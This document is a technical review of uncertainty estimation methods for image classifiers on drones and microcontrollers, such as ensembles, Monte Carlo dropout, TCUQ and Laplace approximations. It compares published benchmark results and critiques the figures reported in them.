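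Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, converted detectors that look for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The large detector's precision fell from 0.718 to 0.546, and its overall detection score fell by 23%. A small detector trained to imitate the large one lost only 5.6% of its detection score, and its precision rose from 0.716 to 0.748. They credit the imitation, but a small detector trained in the ordinary way lost only 5.8%, so size is the likelier explanation. They ran the converted detectors on an Nvidia RTX 5070 graphics processor, not an embedded module, and did not measure calibration error.

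Klein found that a Bayesian network's accuracy and uncertainty estimates collapsed together when the number format had too few bits. The threshold varied with the network and the data. An accuracy test would catch such a collapse, but not the smaller shift in the truck example.

The developer should therefore convert the network first, then use the converted network's outputs to set its confidence scale and conformal threshold. Engineers also call choosing the scaling factors of the 8-bit numbers "calibration". That step needs images but no labels, and it should not use the 500 images of the calibration set. Using them would fit the network to those images but not to the new ones, which undermines exchangeability.

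### Measurements on two microcontrollers

Memory is the tightest limit on a microcontroller. *TCUQ* tests the TCUQ method on two boards, with one network that recognises spoken words and another that classifies small photographs. The method makes one forward pass per input and keeps a short history of earlier outputs. It computes a single uncertainty score from low confidence and from changes in class scores, internal features and labels. The table gives the time per input and the program size. An early-exit ensemble averages answers taken at several depths of one network.

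| Board and task | Plain network | TCUQ | Deep ensemble | Early-exit ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger board, words | 22.9 ms, 295 KB | 24.0 ms, 300 KB | 34.8 ms, 414 KB | 42.1 ms, 450 KB |
| Larger board, photographs | 58.3 ms, 344 KB | 59.5 ms, 356 KB | 96.0 ms, 578 KB | 84.0 ms, 541 KB |
| Smaller board, words | 160 ms, 85 KB | 169 ms, 93 KB | 296 ms, 112 KB | 352 ms, 158 KB |
| Smaller board, photographs | 291 ms, 188 KB | 298 ms, 201 KB | Out of memory | Out of memory |

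TCUQ added 2% to 6% to the plain network's time. Both ensembles ran out of memory on the photograph task on the smaller board, where the plain network already fills most of the 256 KB of program storage. The researchers did not run Monte Carlo dropout on either board because they considered its dropout module impractical there.

The absolute times are less reliable than the ratios. The same paper's energy table gives 8.3 ms instead of 58.3 ms for the plain network on the larger board's photograph task. For words on the smaller board, it gives 53 ms instead of 160 ms, and TCUQ appears faster than the plain network even though it does extra work. In both tables, TCUQ takes about 38% less time than the deep ensemble on the photograph task and about 43% less on the word task.

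The ensemble's size is also unclear. The paper's default is five networks, which should take five times as long as one, but in the measurements the ensemble took between 1.5 and 1.9 times as long. The times are averages over 1,000 runs with interrupts switched off, so they don't show the worst case on a busy device.

TCUQ needs a continuous stream of inputs. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) presents an alternative from the same researchers for isolated inputs. Small added components predict the output of selected layers from the layer before, and a large prediction error signals an unusual input. These components add about 2% to the operations and a few tens of kilobytes to the program, which could use up much of the 68 KB remaining on the smaller board in the photograph task.

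### What TCUQ's threshold controls

TCUQ turns its score into a decision without using any labels in the field. For each input it computes

r = λU + (1 − λ)(1 − C)

where U is the combined warning score, C the top softmax score and λ a weight between 0 and 1. It then keeps a running estimate of the value that only a share α of its scores exceed. If r reaches this threshold, the system may abstain, subject to a separate cap on abstentions.

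With the default α of 0.1, the system abstains on about 10% of inputs once the threshold has settled, but its error rate on the other 90% can vary widely. Suppose it sees 1,000 vehicles on a clear day and would mislabel 40 of them. If it abstains on 100 vehicles, including 30 of those 40, then 10 of the remaining 900 labels are wrong, or 1.1%. In lasting fog, it might mislabel 400 of 1,000. Even if it again abstains on 100 and 90 of those would have been errors, 310 of the remaining 900 labels are wrong, or 34%.

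When the fog first arrives, more scores exceed the old threshold and abstentions may rise. The threshold then climbs as high scores become common, and the abstention rate falls back towards 10% even though the fog remains. An operator watching only that rate could conclude that the problem has passed.

The score is still useful. On the photograph task, a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one in 87% of random pairs, compared with 84% for the plain network's confidence. A developer can therefore claim that TCUQ ranks doubtful inputs well and keeps abstentions near a set rate, but would need labelled examples from the conditions in question to make a claim about the error rate. Labels are hard to get in the field, as *ELLIPSE* (2026) notes for robot navigation, where conformal methods that update during use would typically need human annotation.

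### Specialised chips

Custom circuits can make repeated passes much faster and greatly reduce the energy they use. *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares a graphics processor with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a developer can configure. Both ran dropout-based Bayesian networks with three samples per input. The smaller network took 9.65 ms on the graphics processor and 0.70 ms on the FPGA, and the larger one took 16.73 ms and 3.64 ms. Energy per forward pass fell from 360 to 0.89 mJ for the smaller network and from 625 to 5.64 mJ for the larger. An FPGA may complete three passes within a time or energy limit that would allow only one on a general-purpose module, but the developer has to design the circuits around the network.

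Other designs aim to generate random numbers more efficiently. Khoram proposed a processor that computes with random bitstreams. On an audio task, it used about a hundredth of the energy and a tenth of the time that a microcontroller did, though the evaluation relied partly on figures from circuit-design software. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (2026) presents a Bayesian chip for aerial search and rescue with its own low-energy random number generator.

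Klein and partners used the natural fluctuations of light as the source of randomness. Their prototype holds only a few weights, which rules out large layers, so it could not run the drone's classifier.

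## Averaging several passes: deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

The drone has time for three forward passes per image. A developer can average the scores from these passes and treat the differences between them as a measure of uncertainty. A deep ensemble uses a separately trained network for each pass, while Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and randomly switches off different units each time.

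### Training and averaging an ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the usual recipe. The developer gives several networks of the same design different random starting weights, then trains each one separately on all the training images in its own shuffled order. In use, every network scores the image, and the ensemble's probability for class k is the plain average over the M networks:

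P(k) = (p₁(k) + … + p_M(k)) / M

The paper recommends five networks, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that number.

Different starting weights matter because many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well, and each start tends to lead to a different setting. The resulting networks mostly agree on images like those in training but can disagree on other images.

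Each network can be trained on a different sample of the data to make the networks differ more, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that sampling with replacement made results worse. A sample drawn this way, as large as the original set, contains only about 63% of the distinct images. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) tested a milder version on medical images, in which each member's training left out a different part of the data. Accuracy hardly changed, but the standard ensembles were better calibrated and better at flagging failures.

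Averaging the members' probabilities guarantees that the ensemble's logarithmic training penalty is no higher than the members' average penalty. If two networks assign the true label probabilities of 90% and 10%, their penalties are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The ensemble assigns it 50%, for a penalty of 0.69. Averaging does not guarantee that the ensemble will label at least as many inputs correctly as its members do on average.

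Some developers average the logits instead of the probabilities, which changes the ensemble's confidence. Suppose one network assigns 99% to "military truck" and another assigns it 40%, and the only other class is "civilian truck". Averaging the probabilities gives 70% for "military truck", while averaging the logits gives 89%. A requirement that refers to an ensemble's confidence should therefore specify the averaging rule.

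### Dropping units at random

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the software sets each unit in the chosen layers to zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one unit. Developers normally switch dropout off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. The software then runs the image through the network T times, dropping a new random set of units each time, and averages the T sets of scores.

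The average varies from one run to the next. If the scores for military truck have a standard deviation of 0.15 across passes, the average of T passes has a standard error of 0.15/√T. With the drone's limit of three passes, this is 0.087, so a truck with a long-run average of 80% would score below 75% or above 85% more than half the time. With 20 passes, that would happen about one time in seven. In the image segmentation experiments of *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), the gains diminished after 20 to 30 passes.

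Gal and Ghahramani justify the method as approximate Bayesian inference. In a Bayesian treatment, the training data D make some settings of the weights w more plausible than others, and the ideal prediction averages over all of them:

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w | D) dw

The distribution P(w | D) is the posterior, and nobody can compute the integral over it exactly for a network of useful size. Monte Carlo dropout replaces the posterior with a much simpler distribution, in which units are either present with their trained weights or absent. Each pass uses one random draw from this simpler distribution. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training approximately fits it to the posterior of a statistical model called the deep Gaussian process. The proof in the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* assumes dropout before every layer of weights, which many practical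 systems do not have.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues prefer to interpret dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights, rather than as an approximation to the posterior. They find the ensemble interpretation more plausible when the developer has not tuned the dropout rate on the training data, because any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on those data. Under either interpretation, the passes are variations of a single trained network, and their errors are highly correlated. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

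### Splitting entropy into two parts

Both methods produce several sets of probabilities for each image, and a developer can use entropy to separate two reasons for doubt. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H(p) = −Σ p(k) ln p(k)

It is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The entropy of the averaged probabilities splits exactly into two terms:

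H(average) = average of the members' entropies + disagreement

Suppose two networks classify trucks as military or civilian. In one case, the first network gives "military truck" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. In another case, both give it 0.5.

| Military truck scores | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 0.33 nats | 0.37 nats |
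| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0 |

Software that keeps only the averaged probabilities cannot distinguish disagreement between members from uncertainty within each member, because both can produce the same average. Researchers usually read disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which calls for more training images, and average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which calls for a closer look.

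*Beyond a Single Signal* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, cites a 2022 finding by Everett and colleagues that disagreement detected unfamiliar inputs far better than total entropy did. One likely reason is that total entropy is also high for familiar but blurred images.

The disagreement term cannot exceed ln M, so its maximum for three networks is 1.10 nats, while total entropy over the drone's six classes can reach 1.79 nats. A threshold chosen for five networks therefore may not suit three. The term is also zero whenever all members give the same probabilities, even if they all give 99% to the wrong class.

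### Cheaper ensembles

Researchers have tried to get the benefits of an ensemble with little more memory or computing than a single network needs, either by having the members share weights or by making each member smaller.

BatchEnsemble stores one full set of weights that all its members share. For each layer, every member adds one short list of multipliers for the inputs and another for the outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 266,240. But when Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained four members on handwritten digits in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, the members almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images, and their weights were nearly identical.

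Packed-Ensembles divides a network into narrow subnetworks that run side by side. Four subnetworks that are each half as wide as the original have about a quarter of its weights each, so together they take about as much memory as one ordinary network. However, each subnetwork has less capacity to learn than the original.

MIMO (multi-input multi-output) trains a network to take several images at once and return a separate answer for each. In use, the software copies one image into every input and averages the answers. This takes a single pass, but the ensemble members have to fit inside one network, which may be difficult if the network is small.

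In an early-exit ensemble, the shallow answers come from fewer layers, and a mistake in the first layers affects every answer. *Beyond a Single Signal* cites a 2021 study by Qendro and colleagues that found early-exit ensembles better calibrated than deep ensembles and dropout. On the microcontrollers, however, an early-exit ensemble saved little or no time compared with a deep ensemble.

Distillation trains a single network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities, so the drone needs only one pass and one set of weights. But both cases in the entropy example have the same average, so the new network learns to output 0.5 for both, and its output no longer shows whether the members disagreed. A developer can preserve this information by also training the network to predict the spread of the members' predictions. Even then, the network is trained to match the ensemble only on the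 images used for distillation, and it may behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

### Accuracy, calibration and unfamiliar images

*Torch-Uncertainty*, published in November 2025, compares several of these methods on ImageNet with a Vision Transformer. The deep ensemble has three members. The last two rows of the table give the share of random pairs in which an image from an unknown class received a higher uncertainty score than one from a known class.

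| | Single network | Deep ensemble | Packed-Ensembles | MIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.7% | 82.2% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Share of images it can label with a 5% error rate | 64.2% | 67.6% | 62.0% | 65.7% |
| Unknown classes, very different | 90.8% | 92.1% | 89.8% | 89.1% |
| Unknown classes, similar | 78.0% | 78.8% | 76.4% | 78.1% |

The ensemble tripled the computation and raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. At a 5% error rate, it could label about 34 more images in every 1,000 than the single network. Packed-Ensembles did worse than the single network in every row, and MIMO did slightly better in two rows and worse in two.

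However, calibration was worse for the deep ensemble, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the single network. (The paper labels these values as percentages, but their size indicates that they are fractions.) Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out images, reduced the gap to about 1 point but made the ensemble slightly worse at detecting unknown classes.

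Zamyatin and colleagues found the opposite effect on calibration. They trained an older design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tested it on clean images, heavily corrupted images, and photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

| | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | BatchEnsemble |
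|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Calibration gap, clean | 3.4 points | 2.1 points | 0.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Accuracy, corrupted | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 54.7% |
| Calibration gap, corrupted | 32.3 points | 25.1 points | 20.6 points | 30.8 points |
| House numbers more uncertain, share of pairs | 89.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 88.8% |

Averaging lowers confidence whenever members favour different classes, because the top score of the average is then lower than the average of the members' top scores. Accuracy usually rises a little. Together, these effects correct overconfident networks but make well-calibrated ones underconfident, which helps explain why averaging improved calibration here and worsened it on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues found that newer designs already tend to be underconfident on familiar data, so a developer who builds an ensemble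 from them will probably need to rescale its confidence afterwards.

BatchEnsemble's results were close to the single network's throughout. Zamyatin and colleagues used a smaller network and less training than the original BatchEnsemble paper. Larger versions might do better, but a drone's network is more likely to be small.

Dropout can also make a classifier worse. In a second *Torch-Uncertainty* benchmark, networks labelled pixels in synthetic driving scenes. At a 5% error rate, the plain network could label 96.8% of pixels, the version with ten dropout passes 94.3%, and a deep ensemble of four networks 98.5%. Dropout did help detect unfamiliar objects. When a pixel from an unfamiliar object was paired with a familiar pixel, the dropout version rated the unfamiliar one as more uncertain 83.2% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the plain network and 84.0% for the deep ensemble.

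Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but they cite studies in which the ensembles' advantage shrank once researchers had calibrated the individual networks. They recommend comparing methods that use equal amounts of computation. For the drone, this means comparing an ensemble of three small networks with a single network that takes 18 ms, and with the present 6 ms network. A larger single network might gain more than 1.5 points of accuracy.

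### Counter-drone cameras, ordnance and ship wakes

Camera-based drone detectors easily mistake birds for drones. In *Uncertainty Quantification-Based Unmanned Aircraft System Detection using Deep Ensembles*, Sahay, Birch and colleagues (2022) combined several object detectors and tested them on images from deployed cameras. The ensemble had a lower error rate than single detectors and raised few false alarms on wildlife.

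The same researchers' *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles* (2022) applied the method to classifiers, again with images collected in the field. Uncertainty was low on ordinary test images and high on deliberately altered versions of them, while classification remained accurate. These altered images were the only unfamiliar ones tested, so the result is weak evidence about how the ensemble would respond to a new type of drone.

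A group at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, is using ensembles to find gaps in training data. Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, describe a loop in which they look for images with high uncertainty, generate similar synthetic ones, retrain the drone detector and measure again. In preliminary results, the model was less likely to be right when uncertainty was high. The group has not settled how high uncertainty must be for the system to raise an alert or refuse to decide.

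In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) applied Monte Carlo dropout to a classifier for landmines and unexploded ordnance. They adapted a ResNet-50 network to four classes (grenade, landmine, projectile and rocket) using 5,208 simulated training images. They put a single dropout layer with a rate of 0.1 before the last layer and ran 100 passes per image. The network labelled all 248 clean test images correctly.

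The researchers then altered a grenade image with two standard attacks, which make small changes calculated to cause errors. An attack's strength is the largest change it makes to any pixel value.

| Image | Strength | Label | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | Right | 0.222 |
| One-step attack | 0.001 | Wrong | 0.278 |
| One-step attack | 0.01 | Wrong | 0.434 |
| One-step attack | 0.05 | Wrong | 0.555 |
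| Repeated-step attack | 0.02 | Wrong | 2.454 |
| Repeated-step attack | 0.03 | Wrong | 5.614 |

Every attack raised the score, and Lekhak and colleagues see this as a useful warning signal. But a noisy training image that the network labelled correctly scored 0.839, higher than all three images from the one-step attack. Any threshold that catches those three errors would also reject this correct answer. The attack results come from a single image, so they can't show how often the warning would work.

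The scale of the scores is also a problem. The paper describes them as variances across passes, but the variances of four class probabilities cannot add up to more than 0.75, so the larger scores probably come from logits. In that case, doubling every logit would quadruple the score without changing any predicted label, and a threshold set for one network would not be valid for another.

This design would at least run quickly on the drone, because only the last layer has to be repeated. If that layer takes 1% of the time of a full pass, 100 repetitions need about 12 ms. However, the method does not account for uncertainty in the features that the earlier layers extract.

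How the software combines the passes can matter more than their number. Costa, Sobien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data Fusion Classifier for Ship-Wake Detection*, used dropout on simulated radar images of ship wakes, some rotated to angles missing from the training data. Averaging the passes lowered the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares predicted with true labels, by 1.05% relative to the baseline. A statistical test that used the whole distribution of scores raised the coefficient by 12.5% and identified most of the rotated images as unfamiliar.

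### Objections and replies

Averaging cannot correct an error that all ensemble members share. If three networks each mislabel 10% of images independently, two or more are wrong on 2.8% of images. If they all fail on the same images, the majority is wrong on 10%. Members trained on the same data tend to share more errors than they would if their errors were independent.

In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, a study with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) show how badly this can turn out. They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise ten targets in radar images and to reject other objects. Most or all of the training images came from a simulator, while all the test images were real measurements.

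| Training data | Accuracy on known targets, one network | Accuracy on known targets, 25 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated images only | 43.2% | 35.2% |
| Simulated images and 250 measured ones | 86.2% | 92.2% |

When trained only on simulated images, the ensemble was less accurate than the single network. Flynn and colleagues attribute this to the poor accuracy of the individual networks, which averaging reinforced. Some of the drop may be due to chance, because the baseline is just one network. The ensemble was also slightly worse at separating known targets from unknown objects, but it was better at this when training included measured images.

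In their favor, ensembles worked well once their members had trained on some real data. But adding measured data is the better first step, because the table shows that 250 measured images doubled the accuracy of a single network, a far larger gain than 24 extra networks brought.

A second objection applies only to dropout: its uncertainty depends on a rate that the developer chooses. When dropout acts just before the last layer, the variance of a logit is

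variance = r / (1 − r) × Σ (wᵢxᵢ)²

where r is the dropout rate, xᵢ the value of unit i and wᵢ its weight. (The formula assumes the usual practice of scaling up the remaining units to compensate for the missing ones.) With the same weights, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by nine, although the network has learned nothing new about the vehicle.

One option is to learn the dropout rates during training. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) did this for a network that predicts how a car bumper deforms. Its uncertainty bands contained the reference values in all five held-out simulations, but the paper calls the bands conservative, and overly wide bands would also contain those values. The network predicts quantities, so the result may not carry over to class labels. A simpler option is to fix the rate, treat the output as a score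 without units, and set the threshold on labelled images.

The third objection is that neither method bounds the error rate. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, even the deep ensemble's confidence was off by 20.6 percentage points on average. Supporters can reply that the methods are meant to supply better scores, and that a developer can add a conformal threshold to guarantee coverage as long as exchangeability holds.

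### What a tester can measure

A tester can turn agreement between ensemble members into a claim that can be checked by counting errors, such as "when all three networks choose the same label, that label is right at least 95% of the time". By the zero-failure formula, this claim is supported at 95% confidence if the networks all agree in 59 independent encounters and the label is right every time. As with any claim about abstention, the tester must also report the share of images it covers, which here is how often the networks agree.

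The tester should also count the errors that all the networks share. Suppose the ensemble mislabels 80 of 1,000 vehicles, and all three networks choose the same wrong label for 60 of them. A rule that abstains whenever the networks choose different labels would still let those 60 errors through. To count shared errors, the tester needs each network's output as well as the average, and the contract should provide for that.

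An uncertainty score can rank errors well overall but poorly among confident predictions, where the ranking matters. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) examined a different kind of uncertainty score, from an evidential network that detects drones. Most of the score's apparent success came from errors that already had low detection scores. Among confident detections, it ranked errors no better than the detection score did. A tester can run the same check on an ensemble by keeping only the images classified with, say, at least 90% confidence and measuring how often the ensemble's members disagree more on a misclassified image than on a correctly classified one.

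Dropout also requires a test of repeatability. The tester runs each image through the final software many times and counts how often the label or the decision to abstain changes. If either changes too often, the developer can run more passes or use a fixed set of dropout patterns, as in Masksembles. Fixed patterns give the same image the same scores every time, apart from small rounding differences, but they don't make those scores more accurate.

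## Bayesian networks and corrections to an already trained network

A deep ensemble averages the predictions from a few weight settings that fit the training images. A Bayesian neural network is meant to average the predictions from every plausible setting, giving more influence to those that fit better. Its distribution for one weight might be 0.8 give or take 0.1 if the training images constrain that weight tightly, and 0 give or take 1 if they barely constrain it.

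### Approximating the posterior

Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution of the weights w after training on the data D:

P(w | D) = P(D | w) × P(w) / P(D)

The prior P(w) describes which weights are plausible before training. P(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the true training labels. Both are easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, but P(D) is an average over all settings. If the invented drone's 12 MB network uses four-byte weights, it has three million of them, and trying just two values for each would mean evaluating 2^3,000,000 settings.

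Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing P(D) by moving at random through the settings, staying longer among the better ones, and saving samples. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some runs in the largest experiment of this kind needed more than 60 million passes through a set of small photographs. Each saved sample is also a complete network, and the drone can store only three.

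Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, usually an independent bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the means and spreads to minimise

(average penalty on the training images, with weights drawn from q) + KL(q, prior)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. The first term rewards weights that fit the images, and the second keeps the spreads from shrinking to zero. The drone would need 24 MB to store both a mean and a spread for every weight. For each image, its software would draw up to three sets of weights and average the scores.

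The developer has to train a Bayesian network from scratch with this objective, and the result may be no better than an ordinary network. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Bayesian networks have consistently done worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks. This is probably because q usually settles around one good setting of the weights, while the members of an ensemble reach several.

### A radar classifier under attack

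In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), Ye, Kannan and colleagues at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory used variational networks to detect deception. An enemy can attach small radar reflectors to a vehicle in positions that make a classifier mislabel it. On the MSTAR radar images, one reflector cut the accuracy of three ordinary classifiers from 97–98% to 38–48%, and three reflectors cut it to 8–17%.

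The researchers trained Bayesian versions of the three classifiers and raised an alert when the disagreement between weight samples exceeded a threshold.

| False alarms on unaltered images | Attacked images detected | Attacked images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66–86% | 14–34% |
| 20% | 81–92% | 8–19% |

They also highlighted the pixels that most influenced each label, to show an analyst where the reflectors might be. With 100 pixels highlighted, the maps included 69–94% of the reflectors, but with ten they included only 24–74%.

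Half of the test images were attacked, a far higher share than most operators would see. If 10 of 1,000 images were attacked, the best detector at the 10% setting would raise about 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and an analyst might soon start ignoring alerts.

The researchers set each threshold using 50 unaltered images and 50 from the same attack. The threshold is roughly the lowest value that keeps false alarms within the limit, so it depends mostly on the unaltered images. A developer could therefore set one without examples of the enemy's method, but could not predict how often it would detect a new method. The study did not test an attacker who also tries to keep the disagreement low. It also did not compare the alerts with a simple threshold on an ordinary network's confidence, so it is unclear how much the Bayesian training contributed.

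### Temperature scaling for a delivered network

Buyers often receive a finished network that they cannot retrain, because the contract forbids it or because retraining would invalidate earlier tests. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Quantification for DL* (Skurikhin, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), a test-and-evaluation article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covers the case of a user who cannot see inside the model but needs to know whether it is well calibrated.

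Temperature scaling works even then. It divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax step. The buyer chooses the T that gives the lowest logarithmic penalty on held-out labelled images. With T = 1.5, the score for the truck image with a logit of 4 falls from 76% to 60%. The predicted label never changes, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits. If the logits are unavailable, the buyer can use the logarithms of the softmax scores, which differ from the logits only by a constant that softmax cancels out.

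A few hundred images are usually enough to fit a single number. As with the scaling factors for 8-bit numbers, the buyer should not take these images from the conformal calibration set.

The weakness of temperature scaling is that it uses the same T for every image. If a familiar truck and an unfamiliar vehicle get the same logits, they also get the same confidence after scaling. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a network calibrated this way can still give wrong answers with high confidence when the data shift.

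A buyer can look for such problems by testing on altered copies of the images. Skurikhin and colleagues tested ten classifiers of aerial and satellite scenes this way, changing brightness, contrast and rotation, among other things. ResNet50, an older network, was nearly as accurate and well calibrated as the transformers, a newer design, on the original test images, but it did worse than the transformers on the altered copies.

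### The Laplace approximation in the last layer

The Laplace approximation can reduce confidence more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, without retraining. Its usual form treats only the last layer as uncertain. For two classes it works as follows:

1. Keep the trained last-layer weights w* as the mean of a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Compute the curvature H of the training loss at w*, that is, how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from w*.
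3. Invert H to get the covariance Σ, which describes how uncertain the weights are and how their errors are related.
4. For a new image, take the features φ that enter the last layer and compute the variance of the logit, v = φᵀΣφ.
5. Divide the logit a by a factor that grows with v:

confidence = σ(a / √(1 + πv/8))

The formula approximates the average of σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the two-class version of softmax, over the bell curve of possible logits. With no variance, a logit of 4 gives 98% confidence. With a variance of 9, the divisor is √(1 + 9π/8) ≈ 2.13, which lowers the logit to 1.88 and the confidence to about 87%. The divisor acts as a temperature set separately for each image.

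The variance depends on which features the training images contained. In the two-class case, the curvature is

H = Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) φₙφₙᵀ + I/γ²

where pₙ is the network's score for training image n, I the identity matrix and γ² the prior variance of each weight. Take γ² = 1 and consider one feature in isolation. If it had the value 1 in 1,000 training images with pₙ(1 − pₙ) = 0.1, its weight has a curvature of 101 and a variance of about 0.01. If it was zero in every training image, its weight keeps the prior variance of 1. A new image in which this feature has the value 3 then gets a logit variance of 3² × 1 = 9, as in the example above.

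The correction never changes the label when there are two classes, but it can when there are six, because the usual formula divides each logit by a factor that depends on that logit's variance. If military truck has a logit of 4 with variance 9 and civilian truck has a logit of 2.5 with variance 1, the corrected logits are 1.88 and 2.12, and the label changes from military truck to civilian truck. The buyer therefore has to repeat the accuracy tests after the correction.

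With 512 features and six classes, the full covariance has about 9.4 million entries, too many for the drone's memory. The Kronecker form needs only two matrices, with about 262,000 entries in total.

### What the supplier must hand over

Fitting the correction takes one pass over the training data, as *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) notes for classifiers already in service. The buyer needs the last-layer weights, access to the 512 features, and the training images processed exactly as they were in training. The usual curvature formula uses the network's predicted probabilities, so the buyer does not need the true labels.

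A supplier who cannot release the images could provide their features instead, which would take about 41 MB for 20,000 images. The supplier could also compute the two small matrices and deliver only those, but the buyer could not then check that they came from the full training set. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) mentions another method, which builds the approximation from gradient statistics that common training software already collects, though the supplier would have to save them.

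The buyer's own 500 images cannot replace the 20,000 training images. The curvature is a sum over training images, so using only 500 would make it about 40 times too small and the variances up to 40 times too large.

Two other corrections require more access to the training process. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) continues training at a constant learning rate, records the weights after each pass through the data, and fits a Gaussian distribution to them. A variational Bayesian last layer learns a distribution over the last layer's weights during training and computes the prediction in one forward pass without sampling.

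| Method | Needed from the supplier | Extra memory on the drone | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Scores for each image | One number | 1 |
| Last-layer Laplace, Kronecker form | Last-layer weights and training features | About 1 MB | 1, plus a small matrix calculation |
| Variational last layer | Labelled training data and permission to retrain | Depends on the covariance stored | 1, plus a small calculation |
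| SWAG with 25 recorded settings | Labelled training data and further training | Over 300 MB | One per weight sample, often 30 |
| Variational network | Labelled training data and full retraining | 12 MB | One per weight sample |

SWAG in this form does not fit the drone. A developer could draw three sets of weights in advance and store them like an ensemble, but they would take up as much space as three separately trained networks.

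### Evidence for last-layer corrections

ReLU networks become almost certain of their predictions far from their training data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that for two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights keeps confidence there below a fixed limit under 100%, though the limit can still be high. Far from the data, the logit grows in proportion to distance, but so does its standard deviation. If the logit is 4d and its standard deviation 3d at distance d, the corrected confidence approaches 89% as d grows, while the uncorrected confidence approaches 100%.

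In their two-class test on small photographs, they multiplied the pixel values of noise images by 100. Average confidence on these images was 98.9% for the plain network, 97.6% after temperature scaling and 50.6% with last-layer Laplace. But last-layer Laplace also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

With ten classes, the correction cut confidence on even more extreme noise from 98.7% to 17.4% for a network trained on photographs, but only from 100% to 99.9% for one trained on handwritten digits. No camera could produce these inputs, because their pixel values are far out of range. On real photographs of house numbers, the first network's average confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but it barely got better at distinguishing them from images like its training data.

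Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, released a software library for the method and compared it with alternatives. These are their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on unfamiliar images:

| Method | Average confidence on unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar image rated more uncertain, share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0% | 92.2% |
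| Last-layer Laplace, version chosen for shifted data | 55.7% | 92.4% |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 91.3% |
| Variational network | 58.8% | 88.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 94.0% |

The Laplace correction lowered confidence considerably but hardly changed how the images ranked by uncertainty. If the drone's software abstained on the most uncertain 10% of images, it would abstain on nearly the same ones with or without the correction. The correction is more useful when the value of the probability matters, as in sensor fusion. Its main advantage was that it added very little running time, while SWAG with 30 samples took more than ten times as long as the plain network.

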